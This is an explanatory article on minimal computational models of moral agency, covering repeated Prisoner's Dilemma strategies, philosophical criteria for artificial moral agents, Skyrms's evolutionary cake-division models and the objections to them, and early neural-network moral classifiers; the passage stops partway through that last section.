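# Minimal Computational Models of Moral Agency: How They Are Built and Tested

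## What a minimal model of moral agency is

A minimal computational model of moral agency is a deliberately simple program that a researcher builds to show or explain some part of acting morally. A typical one has two agents that interact over repeated rounds. Each agent is a few lines of code, and it chooses a move by returning it. In every round, both agents choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The program then gives each agent points that depend on both moves.

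With the following payoffs the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example in game theory of a clash between individual and joint interest.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 each | agent 1, partner 4 |
| Agent defects | agent 4, partner 1 | 2 each |

An agent earns one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever its partner does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the partner defects. But if both defect, each gets 2 points, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated. A situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so, is called a social dilemma.

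Repeating the game can make cooperation earn more than defection. Suppose one agent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 4 points in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 22, while tit-for-tat earns 19. The defector outscores its partner but earns less than it would have by cooperating. If nobody knows when the game will end, the benefit of defecting depends on the chance of another round. A single defection against tit-for-tat gains one point immediately, but if the agent then goes back to cooperating, it loses two points in the next round, where it earns 1 instead of 3. Defecting once therefore raises the agent's expected score only when the chance of a next round is below one half.

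A model's target is the real agent, population or behaviour that the model is about. The target of the game above could be two farmers deciding whether to help with each other's harvest, or a whole species over many generations, and the code for a single meeting would look the same. A minimal model keeps only the features that its author thinks necessary to produce the phenomenon under study. Here the author has deliberately left out language, third parties, family ties and any past before the first round. A moral feature is a property of the model's behaviour or inner workings that its author describes in moral terms, such as fairness, helping or guilt. For example, the code of tit-for-tat contains an instruction to copy the other player's previous move, and "reciprocity" is an interpretation of that instruction that may or may not be accurate.

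### Behaviour, judgement, motivation and agency

People call several rather different things models of morality, and it helps to know which of these a given model is about:

- Moral behaviour is conduct that people would describe in moral terms, such as sharing or keeping a bargain. A model of it needs only to produce the right moves.
- Moral judgement is telling right from wrong. A classifier trained on moral cases models judgement without ever doing anything about the cases.
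- Moral motivation is whatever moves an agent to do the right thing, for instance concern for the other party as opposed to hope of a return.
- Moral agency is the capacity to act on moral considerations and, on many accounts, to be answerable for so acting.

Two small programs can make the same moves for different reasons. One returns whichever move will bring it the most points over the game. The other returns the move that gives both agents the most points combined. In a single round, the selfish program defects and the other cooperates, because cooperating makes the total 6 instead of 5 if the partner cooperates, and 5 instead of 4 if the partner defects. Against a tit-for-tat partner in a long game with no known end, both programs cooperate in every round, so a test for motive requires a different game, such as a single round.

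### Agents that learn from reward

Tit-for-tat follows a rule written in advance. Many models instead contain agents that learn their rule by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that have brought more of it. Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, built an early example out of matchboxes, a machine called Menace that played noughts and crosses and was described in 1961. It had a box for each of some 300 positions, and coloured beads in the box stood for the legal moves. To make a move, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. If the machine lost, he removed the bead he had drawn for each move. If it drew, he returned each bead with one more of the same colour, and if it won, with three more. After enough games the machine no longer lost.

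Programs keep numbers where Menace had beads. In Q-learning, a common version, the program stores an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*, and after each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*) ]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and the "max" term is the program's estimate for the best action *a*′ available there. The step size α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much future reward counts. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0, a reward of 4 raises an estimate of 2 to 2.2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with γ at 0 whose reward is its own points learns to defect, because defecting earns one more point whatever the partner does in that round. If γ is high enough, the same agent can learn to cooperate with a partner who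 retaliates. The designer chooses what counts as reward, and that choice determines much of the model's moral content.

### What moral agency is taken to require

Whether any of these programs could be a moral agent, rather than a model of one, depends on what moral agency requires. Brey (2014) finds three features in most definitions: a moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong; others expect it to follow moral standards; and it is responsible for its actions and accountable for their consequences. Only rational adult humans meet this standard conception, and no program of any size comes close to meeting it.

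Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set the bar far lower. They ask for three properties:

- interactivity: the agent responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a system has these properties depends on what they call the level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer takes into account. Someone who watches Menace play one game sees it respond to its opponent and make unpredictable moves, but does not see its rules change. After a long series of games, the same observer can tell that its way of playing has changed, so Menace now has all three properties and counts as an agent. Someone who also looks into the boxes and reads the operator's instructions sees a fixed procedure for moving beads, so at this level Menace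 is not adaptable.

Floridi and Sanders count an agent in this sense as a moral agent if it can perform good or evil actions. In their test, an observer sets a threshold on the observable features, and the agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. In the repeated game, an observer might require that an agent never defect on a partner who cooperated in the previous round, a rule that tit-for-tat satisfies. For an email filter, the threshold could be a maximum share of wrongly sorted messages, which people would have to choose. An agent can meet these definitions without having free will, mental states or responsibility. Similarly, a search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost walker is a source of good, though nobody holds the dog morally responsible.

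Critics have attacked both the low bar and the role of the observer. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to ask whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it, and concludes that the designer remains responsible. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object to inferring agency from outward behaviour. They also deny that agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, because it would then not be a property of the system. Instead, they sort systems by mechanism. The simplest map input directly to output, as an ordinary on/off thermostat does. Others have memory but follow a fixed rule. In a third class, the rule itself changes with the system's own past activity. Only this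 class meets their condition, which they present as necessary but not sufficient for agency. Tit-for-tat falls in the middle class, because it remembers one move but always responds to it by the same rule. A learner whose way of choosing changes with experience goes beyond that class. The two accounts agree that this difference between fixed and learning agents matters to agency and is not only technical.

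The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of machine, in 2006 and again in Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. An ethical impact agent merely has ethical consequences. An implicit ethical agent has automatic ethical reactions to situations. An explicit ethical agent has general principles of conduct, or acts as if it does, and adjusts or interprets them to fit different situations. A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements about a wide variety of situations and can often give some justification for them. A program that always cooperates because its author gave it that one instruction is at most implicit. The program that totals both agents' points has something closer to a principle, though a very narrow one. Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit may be a matter of degree.

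Moor reports that many people see a "bright line" between full ethical agents and the other kinds, arguing either that no machine can become a full ethical agent or that only full ethical agents are ethical agents at all. Winfield, in *How ethical is your ethical robot*, thinks robotics has just begun to produce explicit ethical agents. He sees a "huge gulf" between these and full ethical agents, which he expects would need something close to human intelligence.

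### Four capacities, and the dispute over consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She examines four capacities that moral agency requires.

Semler's first requirement for moral agency is action that springs from beliefs, desires and intentions. She notes that on some minimal views even simple reinforcement learners are agents, but moral agency requires more. A moral agent must also have moral concepts such as wrongness or equality, and at the very least be able to tell a moral norm from a convention. It must respond to moral reasons too. Her example is a man choosing a way home, where the short route would injure a bystander. He has to notice the injury, count it against the short route, and be disposed to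 choose differently if the facts were different. The last requirement is moral understanding, a grasp of why something is wrong. Semler adopts the philosopher Alison Hills's test, under which someone who understands can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and apply it to a similar case.

In Semler's view, none of the four requires phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experiences such as pain. Believing that Switzerland is a country, for example, has no particular feel. A being that had never felt pain could still know that others want to avoid it and that causing it is bad, and this would be enough for it to know its obligations. Semler also considers a philosophical zombie, an imagined being that functions exactly as a human does but feels nothing. If the zombie harms someone, can explain why that was wrong and offers compensation, she sees no clear reason to excuse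 it.

Many philosophers disagree, and Semler sets out their arguments. Raffaele Rodogno holds that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions, much as a blind person misses part of what "red" means. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" and argues that an agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though it need not have felt every kind of pain. Another argument, about accountability, is that praise and punishment seem to make sense only for a being that can feel something like pride or shame.

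Semler replies to Véliz that people understand many harms they have never undergone, so felt experience cannot fully account for that understanding. She concedes that the people in her examples are conscious of other things, and that nothing that now exists has moral understanding without consciousness. She claims only to have shifted the burden of proof, which seems about right. Her argument has force against anyone who already explains responsibility by the ability to recognise and follow reasons. As she allows, it has much less force against theories that base responsibility on emotions. The zombie example adds little against those theories, since the zombie passes every functional test by stipulation.

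Semler (2025) thinks consciousness matters morally. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, she argues that even competent non-conscious moral agents would differ from human ones in moral status and in feeling, so people would have grounds to reserve some decisions for humans. She imagines these agents acting "from morality, rather than merely in accordance with morality".

The dispute makes less difference to the programs in this field than one might expect. Semler herself excludes cash machines and simple chatbots, so both camps would deny that tit-for-tat is a moral agent. Going through the requirements one at a time is more useful than trying to settle the dispute.

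| Requirement | Who asks for it | Tit-for-tat | Small reinforcement learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | Floridi and Sanders | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Floridi and Sanders | No, it changes only when the partner moves | Yes, whether or not the observer can see the code |
| Adaptability | Floridi and Sanders | No | Yes, over many games and with the code hidden |
| Action from beliefs, desires and intentions | Semler | No | Doubtful; it has estimates and a reward |
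| Moral concepts | Semler | No | No |
| Response to moral reasons | Semler | No, it reacts to a move | In fragments, if the reward tracks something of moral weight |
| Moral understanding | Semler | No | No |
| Responsibility | Brey | No | No |

A small program can meet the structural requirements and imitate a small part of reasons-responsiveness, but the rest has to come from the researcher's interpretation. A minimal model therefore nearly always represents only part of moral agency, usually behaviour. Claiming that it has full moral agency requires a definition as permissive as that of Floridi and Sanders.

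### What the models are for

Researchers build such models for at least three purposes. The oldest is to explain how morality arose. In a simulation, strategies that earn more become more common, and the researcher checks whether cooperation spreads. *Artificial Morality*, an encyclopedia article, describes how the political scientist Robert Axelrod used tit-for-tat in this way, but cautions that the strategy's success shows only that playing it is rational if enough others do. The same is true of infinitely many other strategies in the repeated game. The ethical question then becomes which of many workable norms a society should have, rather than which strategy is best. Philosophers disagree about whether models this simple explain anything.

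A more modest purpose is to test whether a mechanism is sufficient. To test a claim that guilt, or the memory of past favours, is enough to keep cooperation going, the modeller writes a program with that mechanism and little else, then runs it. *Simulation Ethics* recommends simulation as a guide to ethical inquiry for similar reasons, using guilt, tolerance and reciprocity as its cases. *Blueprints for Machine Ethics* (2024) describes a "digital terrarium" for comparing several socio-ethical models within one framework, and its experiments also examine how individual agents' greed affects whether a society succeeds or fails. A positive result shows that the mechanism is enough in the model, but leaves open whether real societies work that way.

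The remaining purpose is to build machines that behave morally. Sullins (2005), in *Ethics and Artificial Life*, shows how easily modelling leads to building. Artificial life has two goals: to describe living systems through computer models made of simple agents, and to find out whether people can create living things in software or by biotechnology. The second goal rests on the hypothesis that life is a set of computable functions that any medium could carry. Sullins thinks artificial life can likewise be used in ethics both to model moral systems and to create artificial moral agents.

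If moral agency consists in certain functions, as Semler's argument would allow, then a program that had all of them would be a moral agent and not just a model of one. If it also requires feeling, and feeling is more than function, even a complete model would remain a model. In practice, explanation and engineering also call for different designs. A modeller who wants to explain cooperation simplifies the world until one mechanism is visible, whereas an engineer whose robot will work among people has to include most of the detail the modeller leaves out.

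## Populations of agents with fixed strategies

In an evolutionary game model, many simple agents play a game with one another, and strategies that earn more points become more common. Each agent keeps the same strategy while it plays. The mix of strategies changes only because some agents leave more offspring than others, or because agents copy those that have done better. The agents don't reason about what is right, so if equal sharing spreads, it is because agents who share equally earn more than the rest.

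### The parts of an evolutionary game model

To build such a model, a researcher has to decide on six things:

- the strategies that agents can have, such as "always defect" or "demand half";
- the payoffs, which give the points for each pair of strategies that can meet;
- the matching rule, which determines who plays whom, for example random pairs from the whole population or only neighbours;
- the updating rule, by which agents reproduce or imitate one another after each round of play;
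- the starting mix, meaning the share of the population that has each strategy at the outset;
- what to count at the end, such as the share of runs in which one strategy takes over.

Small differences in these choices can produce different models of the same scenario. In the cake-division game discussed below, two agents get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole cake. In a version for NetLogo, a programming environment for agent-based simulations, both agents die instead. The order in which agents update can also matter.

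The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* distinguishes two ways of analysing a model. In the static approach, researchers look for an evolutionarily stable strategy. When almost everyone uses such a strategy, a small group using any other strategy earns less and so cannot invade. In the dynamic approach, researchers specify how the share of the population using each strategy changes, then follow those changes over time. A static analysis can show that a population will stay in a particular state, but not that it would ever reach that state.

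### The replicator equation

The most common rule for the dynamic approach is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in biology in 1978. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, writes it like this:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ [ U(*x*ᵢ | *x*) − U(*x* | *x*) ]

- *x*ᵢ is the share of the population that has strategy *i*, between 0 and 1.
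- *x* without a subscript is the whole list of shares, in other words the current state of the population.
- d*x*ᵢ/d*t* is the speed at which the share of strategy *i* is changing.
- U(*x*ᵢ | *x*) is the average payoff of strategy *i* in that state.
- U(*x* | *x*) is the average payoff of the whole population.

A strategy therefore grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. Because the bracket is multiplied by *x*ᵢ, a common strategy gains or loses more of the population than a rare one whose payoff differs from the average by the same amount, and an extinct strategy never comes back.

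Suppose a share *c* of a population cooperates, the rest defect, and agents are paired at random for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. A cooperator earns 3*c* + 1(1 − *c*) = 1 + 2*c* on average, and a defector earns 4*c* + 2(1 − *c*) = 2 + 2*c*. Defectors always average one point more, so cooperators die out from any starting mix that contains a defector.

The result is different when agents play ten rounds and a share *t* of the population plays tit-for-tat while the rest always defect. Using the ten-round scores from the earlier example, with 20 points each for two constant defectors, tit-for-tat players average 19 + 11*t* points and defectors average 20 + 2*t*. The share playing tit-for-tat grows if *t* is above 1/9 and shrinks if it is below. A population in which everyone plays tit-for-tat and one in which everyone defects are both stable, and the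 starting mix determines which one is reached. The set of starting mixes that lead to an outcome is called its basin of attraction.

Simulations often use a version with separate generations, in which a strategy's share in the next generation is its current share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. The equation was first a model of asexual reproduction, but it also describes a culture in which people imitate strategies in proportion to their success. It assumes a population so large that chance does not affect the shares.

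### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod organised around 1980 and described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). For the first, he invited game theorists to submit programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He received 14 entries and added a program that moved at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. In each round, both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other got none. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and scored the most points overall.

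Axelrod published the results and held another tournament, with 62 entries from six countries. The length of the games was uncertain this time, so no program could safely plan to defect on the last move. The entrants knew which program had won the previous tournament and could design theirs to beat it. Rapoport resubmitted tit-for-tat, and it won again.

Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its partner in any single game, since it never defects more often than its partner. It won on total points because it settled into cooperation with many of the other entries and lost little to the aggressive ones, which did badly against each other. Axelrod also ran the entries as an evolving population, in which each program's share grew in proportion to its score. Programs that scored well by exploiting weak opponents declined once those opponents had gone, and tit-for-tat ended with the largest share.

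As the 1/9 threshold suggests, tit-for-tat would lose in a field of almost all constant defectors. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) argue in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* that success in the tournaments can explain human behaviour only if situations with the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma have been common in human life. Axelrod's main example was trench warfare in the First World War, where soldiers on opposing sides often avoided shooting to kill unless the other side had done so. D'Arms et al. doubt that this example fits, because a soldier at the front seems to have had nothing to gain by shooting first, and without such a gain the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

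The programs don't need any moral psychology either. Veit points out in *Modeling Morality* that even the complex entries can be interpreted in purely behavioural terms. Axelrod later built a "norms game" in which agents can also punish defectors.

### Danielson's conditional cooperators

Tit-for-tat responds only to its partner's past moves, so it cannot protect itself in a single round. The agents in the philosopher Peter Danielson's 1992 book, also called *Artificial Morality*, had more information. They were programs that could determine how the other program made its decisions and make their own cooperation conditional on that.

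Danielson was responding to David Gauthier, who argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it is rational to become the kind of person who cooperates with others of the same kind. Danielson represents this person as a conditional cooperator, a program that cooperates with any partner that will cooperate with it. With the payoffs used earlier, two conditional cooperators earn 3 points each. A conditional cooperator defects against a constant defector, so nobody can exploit it.

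But Danielson's reciprocal cooperator can outscore the conditional cooperator, because it cooperates only when this is necessary to get its partner's cooperation. It cooperates with conditional cooperators, which would otherwise defect. Against an agent that cooperates with everyone, it defects and gets 4 points, where a conditional cooperator would get 3. The two programs score the same against every other type mentioned here, so the reciprocal cooperator comes out ahead wherever there are unconditional cooperators.

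The agent that does best is cooperative in a recognisable sense, but it also takes advantage of the most generous members of the population, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to derive morality from self-interest. The model also depends on agents reading each other correctly, which is hard even for programs. If two conditional cooperators each run the other's code before choosing a move, neither ever finishes. A program can avoid this by comparing texts and cooperating only with exact copies of itself, but it will then refuse to cooperate with a program that behaves identically if even one line is written differently. In other models, agents don't read code and instead act on what they have heard about a partner.

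### Dividing a cake

Skyrms's best-known model deals with fairness rather than cooperation, and its agents know nothing about their partners. In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, Skyrms takes the setting from John Nash's work on bargaining. Two people have come by a cake through luck, and neither has a special claim to it. Each writes down the share they want and hands the paper to a referee. If the two shares add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, they get nothing.

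Nearly everyone who plays this game asks for half. Skyrms cites an experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which all the subjects, given a dollar to divide, agreed on an equal split. Self-interest alone does not explain this, because the equal split is only one of very many Nash equilibria, in which neither player could gain by changing only their own demand. If one player is going to demand two thirds, for example, the other does best by demanding one third, and the same is true of any other pair of demands that adds up to exactly the whole.

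Skyrms therefore asks how the strategies would fare in an evolving population. The simplest version has three types, which he calls modest, fair and greedy. The table shows how much the agent in each row receives.

| | Meets modest | Meets fair | Meets greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest (demands 1/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fair (demands 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Greedy (demands 2/3) | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

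Let *m*, *f* and *g* be the shares of modest, fair and greedy agents, and suppose that the model pairs them at random. Their average payoffs are then:

- modest: 1/3
- fair: ½(1 − *g*)
- greedy: ⅔*m*

An all-fair population is stable when a few modest or greedy newcomers enter it. Fair agents earn almost 1/2, since they hardly ever meet a greedy one. Modest newcomers earn 1/3, and greedy newcomers earn almost nothing because nearly everyone they meet demands half, so both kinds decline. Skyrms shows that any population that is more than 70% fair also moves to all fair, because a fair agent then earns at least 0.35, which is more than either alternative can earn.

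No other single strategy is stable in this way. If everyone is modest, both fair and greedy agents can invade, because they get the larger amounts they ask for. If everyone is greedy, everyone gets nothing, so the modest strategy spreads once a newcomer uses it and gets 1/3.

A mixture can be stable, however. Suppose half the population is modest and half greedy. Modest agents earn 1/3. Greedy agents get 2/3 in half of their meetings and nothing in the rest, so they also earn 1/3. If the greedy share rises to 55%, greedy agents earn only 2/3 × 0.45 = 0.30 and their share falls again. If it drops to 45%, they earn about 0.37 and it recovers. A few fair agents who join this population get 1/2 from modest partners and nothing from greedy ones, an average of 1/4, so they earn less than everyone else and die out.

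In the unequal mix, greedy and modest agents both average 1/3 of the cake, compared with 1/2 in the all-fair population. Some cake is wasted because two greedy agents who meet get nothing, and two modest agents leave a third unclaimed. But no small group can do better by changing its demand.

At one more resting point, half the population is modest, a third is greedy and a sixth is fair, and each type earns 1/3. This point is unstable, so small disturbances generally move the population either to all fair or to the unequal mix.

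The outcome depends on the starting mix of strategies. With 30% modest, 40% fair and 30% greedy, fair agents earn 0.35, compared with a population average of 0.30. Their share rises to about 47% in the next generation and 55% in the one after, and they eventually take over. With 45% modest, 10% fair and 45% greedy, fair agents earn 0.275, compared with an average of about 0.31, and their share falls towards zero.

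### How often fair division wins

To estimate the size of each basin of attraction, a researcher can start the model from many random mixes and count how often it reaches each outcome. Alexander and Skyrms (1999) did this in *Bargaining with Neighbors* for a finer version of the game, in which two agents divide ten dimes and can demand any whole number of them. They ran the replicator dynamics with separate generations 100,000 times.

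| Final state | Runs out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Mix of 4 and 6 | 27,469 |
| Mix of 3 and 7 | 8,801 |
| Mix of 2 and 8 | 1,483 |
| Mix of 1 and 9 | 38 |
| Mix of 0 and 10 | 0 |

Fair division is the most likely outcome, and more unequal mixes appear less often. The share of starting points that led to fair division stayed between 57% and 63% when the money was divided into larger or smaller units, so more than a third of the runs still ended in an unequal state. The frequencies also depend on treating every starting mix as equally likely, and nobody knows the starting mix of any real society.

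One possible remedy, which Alexander and Skyrms discuss, is for agents to occasionally try a strategy at random. Eventually, enough of them will do so at once to push the population out of an unequal mix. The economist Peyton Young proved that as these experiments become rarer, the share of time that the population spends in fair division approaches one. But the wait is so long that Alexander and Skyrms say this explanation "lives at infinity". In the mix of fours and sixes, a third of the agents demand 6, and agents who demand 5 earn more than those who demand 4 only when less than a fifth of the population demands 6. With 10,000 agents, 1,334 of those who demand 6 would have to switch to 5 at the same moment.

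### What happens when like meets like

Skyrms's own remedy was to drop random pairing. He supposed that agents meet their own type more often than chance would predict, and he measured the excess by a number *e* between 0 and 1. If *x*ᵢ is the share of type *i* in the population, an agent of that type meets another of its own type with probability

*x*ᵢ + *e*(1 − *x*ᵢ)

and it meets each other type *j* with probability (1 − *e*)*x*ⱼ. With *e* at 0 the pairing is random, and with *e* at 1 agents meet only their own type.

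This helps fair agents because they do better with their own type than the others do with theirs. Two fair agents get 1/2 each, two modest agents get 1/3 each, and two greedy agents get nothing. Skyrms worked out the case *e* = 1/5 and found that the unequal mix was no longer stable. Any population with some fair agents ended up all fair.

How much correlation is needed? The following steps are original arithmetic on Skyrms's formulas and do not come from his paper.

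1. A modest agent earns 1/3 whatever *e* is.
2. If there are no fair agents, a greedy agent meets a modest one with probability (1 − *e*)*m* and earns ⅔(1 − *e*)*m*. The mix is in balance when this equals 1/3, which requires (1 − *e*)*m* = 1/2. The modest share is therefore 1/(2(1 − *e*)). It is one half without correlation and rises to 5/8 when *e* is 1/5, because greedy agents now waste more of their meetings on each other.
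3. A very rare fair agent meets another fair agent with probability *e* and a modest one with probability (1 − *e*)*m*, which is 1/2. It gets half the cake in both cases, so it earns *e*/2 + 1/4.
4. Everyone else earns 1/3. Fair agents therefore increase if *e*/2 + 1/4 > 1/3, that is, if *e* > 1/6.

Agents that demand half can thus invade the unequal mix once *e* exceeds 1/6. This mix has already shifted towards modest agents, so it is not an exact half-and-half split. The growth rate of rare fair agents is their payoff minus the average, or *e*/2 − 1/12. This gives −1/12 for *e* = 0 and +1/60 for *e* = 1/5, which match the values in Skyrms's stability analysis of the two cases.

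The unstable balance of all three types disappears at the same threshold. Fair agents make up (1/6 − *e*)/(1 − *e*) of the population at this balance, which falls from 1/6 without correlation to zero when *e* reaches 1/6. Below the threshold, a population can still get stuck in inequality, but as *e* rises, it needs fewer fair agents to avoid this.

### The objection: where does the correlation come from?

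The whole result depends on the probability of one in six, though that looks like a modest requirement. D'Arms and colleagues accept Skyrms's calculations. They built their own version with a finite population and random pairings, and it reproduced his results both with and without correlation. They object that he gives little reason to think agents would meet their own type more often than chance predicts.

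Relatives tend to live near each other, so correlation would be reasonable to assume if the strategies were genetic. But Skyrms offers no evidence that people inherit a strategy for this game, and he wants his account to cover cultural change as well. Correlation is also reasonable to assume if children learn their strategy from the people they grow up with and later bargain with. It is much less reasonable if people choose strategies by working out which will get them the most. Someone surrounded by modest people would do best to become greedy, and would then be unlike everyone around them.

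D'Arms and colleagues then asked which agents would want to meet their own type if they had some ability to choose. Fair agents would, since this protects them from greedy partners. Modest agents have no reason to care. Greedy agents have good reason to avoid each other. The researchers changed the model in three steps:

- When only fair agents favoured their own type, with a correlation of 0.2, the unequal mix became stable again.
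- When greedy agents also avoided their own type to the same degree, its basin of attraction grew by about 67%.
- When agents had to pay a cost for being selective about partners, the basin grew by roughly another 13%. Modest agents never pay this cost, because they get the same amount from everyone.

The arithmetic above explains the first of these results. If greedy agents no longer meet each other more often than chance predicts, the unequal mix stays at half and half. A rare fair agent then earns *e*/2 + (1 − *e*)/4, which exceeds 1/3 only if *e* is above 1/3. That is twice the correlation fair agents need when greedy agents are also correlated, so 0.2 is no longer enough.

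This is a strong objection because people can often choose in the situations the cake game is supposed to represent. D'Arms and colleagues note that real bargaining has no referee who eats the cake. The nearest equivalents are cases where two people must agree before they can take up an opportunity, or where the goods spoil while they argue. People in these cases usually know each other and have some idea of what the other will ask for.

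### The reply: bargaining with neighbours

Alexander and Skyrms built a model in which correlation arises without being programmed in. They placed 10,000 agents on a 100 by 100 grid. Each agent plays the ten-dimes game with its eight neighbours and adds up its winnings. It then copies the strategy of its most successful neighbour if that neighbour won more than it did. Because agents copy their neighbours, those with the same strategy end up next to each other.

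Fair division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after an average of about 16 generations, compared with 46 for the replicator dynamics. In all the runs where it failed, fewer than 17 of the 10,000 agents had demanded half at the start. Alexander and Skyrms also started some runs with no fair agents, which left a population of agents demanding four or six. They then let agents occasionally try a new strategy at random, and as soon as a small cluster of agents demanding five appeared, it spread over the whole grid.

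The payoffs at the edge of such a cluster explain why. A fair agent one row behind the edge has eight fair neighbours and earns 8 × 5 = 40. The strongest opponent is an agent who demands 6 and whose neighbours outside the cluster all demand 4. It gets nothing from the three fair agents it faces and 6 from each of its five other neighbours, for a total of 30. The fair agents it faces earn 35 each. No fair agent therefore has a reason to copy the agent demanding 6, and the cluster grows.

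An agent who demands 9 can do better for a while if it has five neighbours who demand 1. It earns 5 × 9 = 45, more than any agent nearby, so all its neighbours copy it. The agents who demand 9 are then next to each other and get nothing from one another, and fair agents take back their positions within two generations.

The grid model differs from the replicator dynamics in both its copying rule and its use of neighbours, and either could have caused the change. Alexander and Skyrms separated their effects by running each combination 10,000 times. The alternative copying rule lets an agent imitate any neighbour more successful than itself, with a probability proportional to that neighbour's success. The table shows how many runs ended in fair division.

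| | Copy the best neighbour | Copy in proportion to success |
|---|---|---|
| Same neighbours every generation | 9,972 | 9,973 |
| New random "neighbours" every generation | 6,833 | 6,964 |

The copying rule makes almost no difference. Having the same neighbours over time makes nearly all of it.

The grid model answers part of the objection. It shows that correlation can arise without any preference for one's own type, because people deal with those nearby and imitate those who do well. But it does not cover agents who choose their partners. In the model by D'Arms and colleagues, inequality persists because greedy agents can walk away from each other, which they cannot do on the grid. Which model is better depends on how freely people in early societies could choose whom to bargain with. Alexander and Skyrms suggest that dealing with neighbours may be closer to the early phases of human culture,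 but they call both of their models "artificial abstractions".

Skyrms also replied directly to D'Arms and colleagues, proving that his correlated model keeps its qualitative behaviour under any sufficiently small change to its equations. The result for *e* = 1/5 also holds for every updating rule under which strategies become more common when they earn more than average and less common when they earn less. He suspected that higher levels of correlation and avoidance would make the unequal mix unstable again in their model too, but did not work this out. He agreed with their main point, that completing the explanation would require independent arguments that this much correlation existed while the norm was evolving. He claimed only that his models begin to explain the equal split.

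Levy's *Game Theory, Indirect Modeling and the Origins of Morality* reports that Alexander later extended the neighbour model to several other kinds of social network and more ways of imitating, and that populations still showed a strong tendency to settle on equal division. All these models assume that the two players are alike in every relevant way, so neither is needier and neither did more to produce the cake. Neil Tennant's *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* reports very different results when the dispositions have a genetic basis and the population reproduces sexually.

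Fair division is even less likely to emerge when the population is divided into visible groups. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, argues that once a model includes social categories, fairness is no longer the expected result and discriminatory norms often emerge instead. In the cake game, for example, suppose agents demand half from members of their own group, but when the two groups meet, members of one always demand 2/3 and members of the other always demand 1/3. Every meeting then uses up the whole cake, and nobody can gain by changing their demand alone. A member of the disadvantaged group who demanded half from the other group would get nothing. In the original model, inequality was wasteful because greedy agents kept meeting each other, and fair agents could displace it if they met their own type often enough. When agents can use group labels to decide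 what to demand, that waste disappears, and so does the efficiency advantage that made fair division spread.

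## Single agents that classify cases or foresee harm

Another family of minimal models represents the competence of a single agent faced with a single case. The agent takes in a description of the situation and produces either a verdict or a movement. Agents in the population models don't examine the situation, so one whose strategy is to demand half the cake does so whether its partner is starving or well fed. The single-agent models differ in their inputs, their internal processing and the ways they fail.

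### Learning moral categories from examples

*A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (Muntean and Howard, 2016) proposes an agent that learns to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral. Its input is "moral data", which describe how people typically behave, together with a set of dispositional traits. A disposition is a stable tendency, such as an honest person's tendency to tell the truth even when a lie would be easier. When the agent meets a new situation, it should predict a behaviour consistent with the examples it learned from. Muntean and Howard enlarged the model in *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017).

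Their main premise is that moral agents should learn patterns from data rather than follow rules. They contrast this with designs that check each action separately. They connect it with virtue ethics, which judges character before acts, and with moral particularism, the view that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another, so that no list of general principles captures morality. Building a program on rules assumes from the start that particularism is false.

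The agent sorts cases with an artificial neural network, a program made of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the results and passes on a number. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes an earlier experiment in which the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained such a network on 22 moral cases. "Jack kills Jill, innocent lives are saved" was labeled permissible, and "Jack kills Jill, Jack makes lots of money" was labeled not permissible. Most cases also appeared with Jack and Jill swapped.

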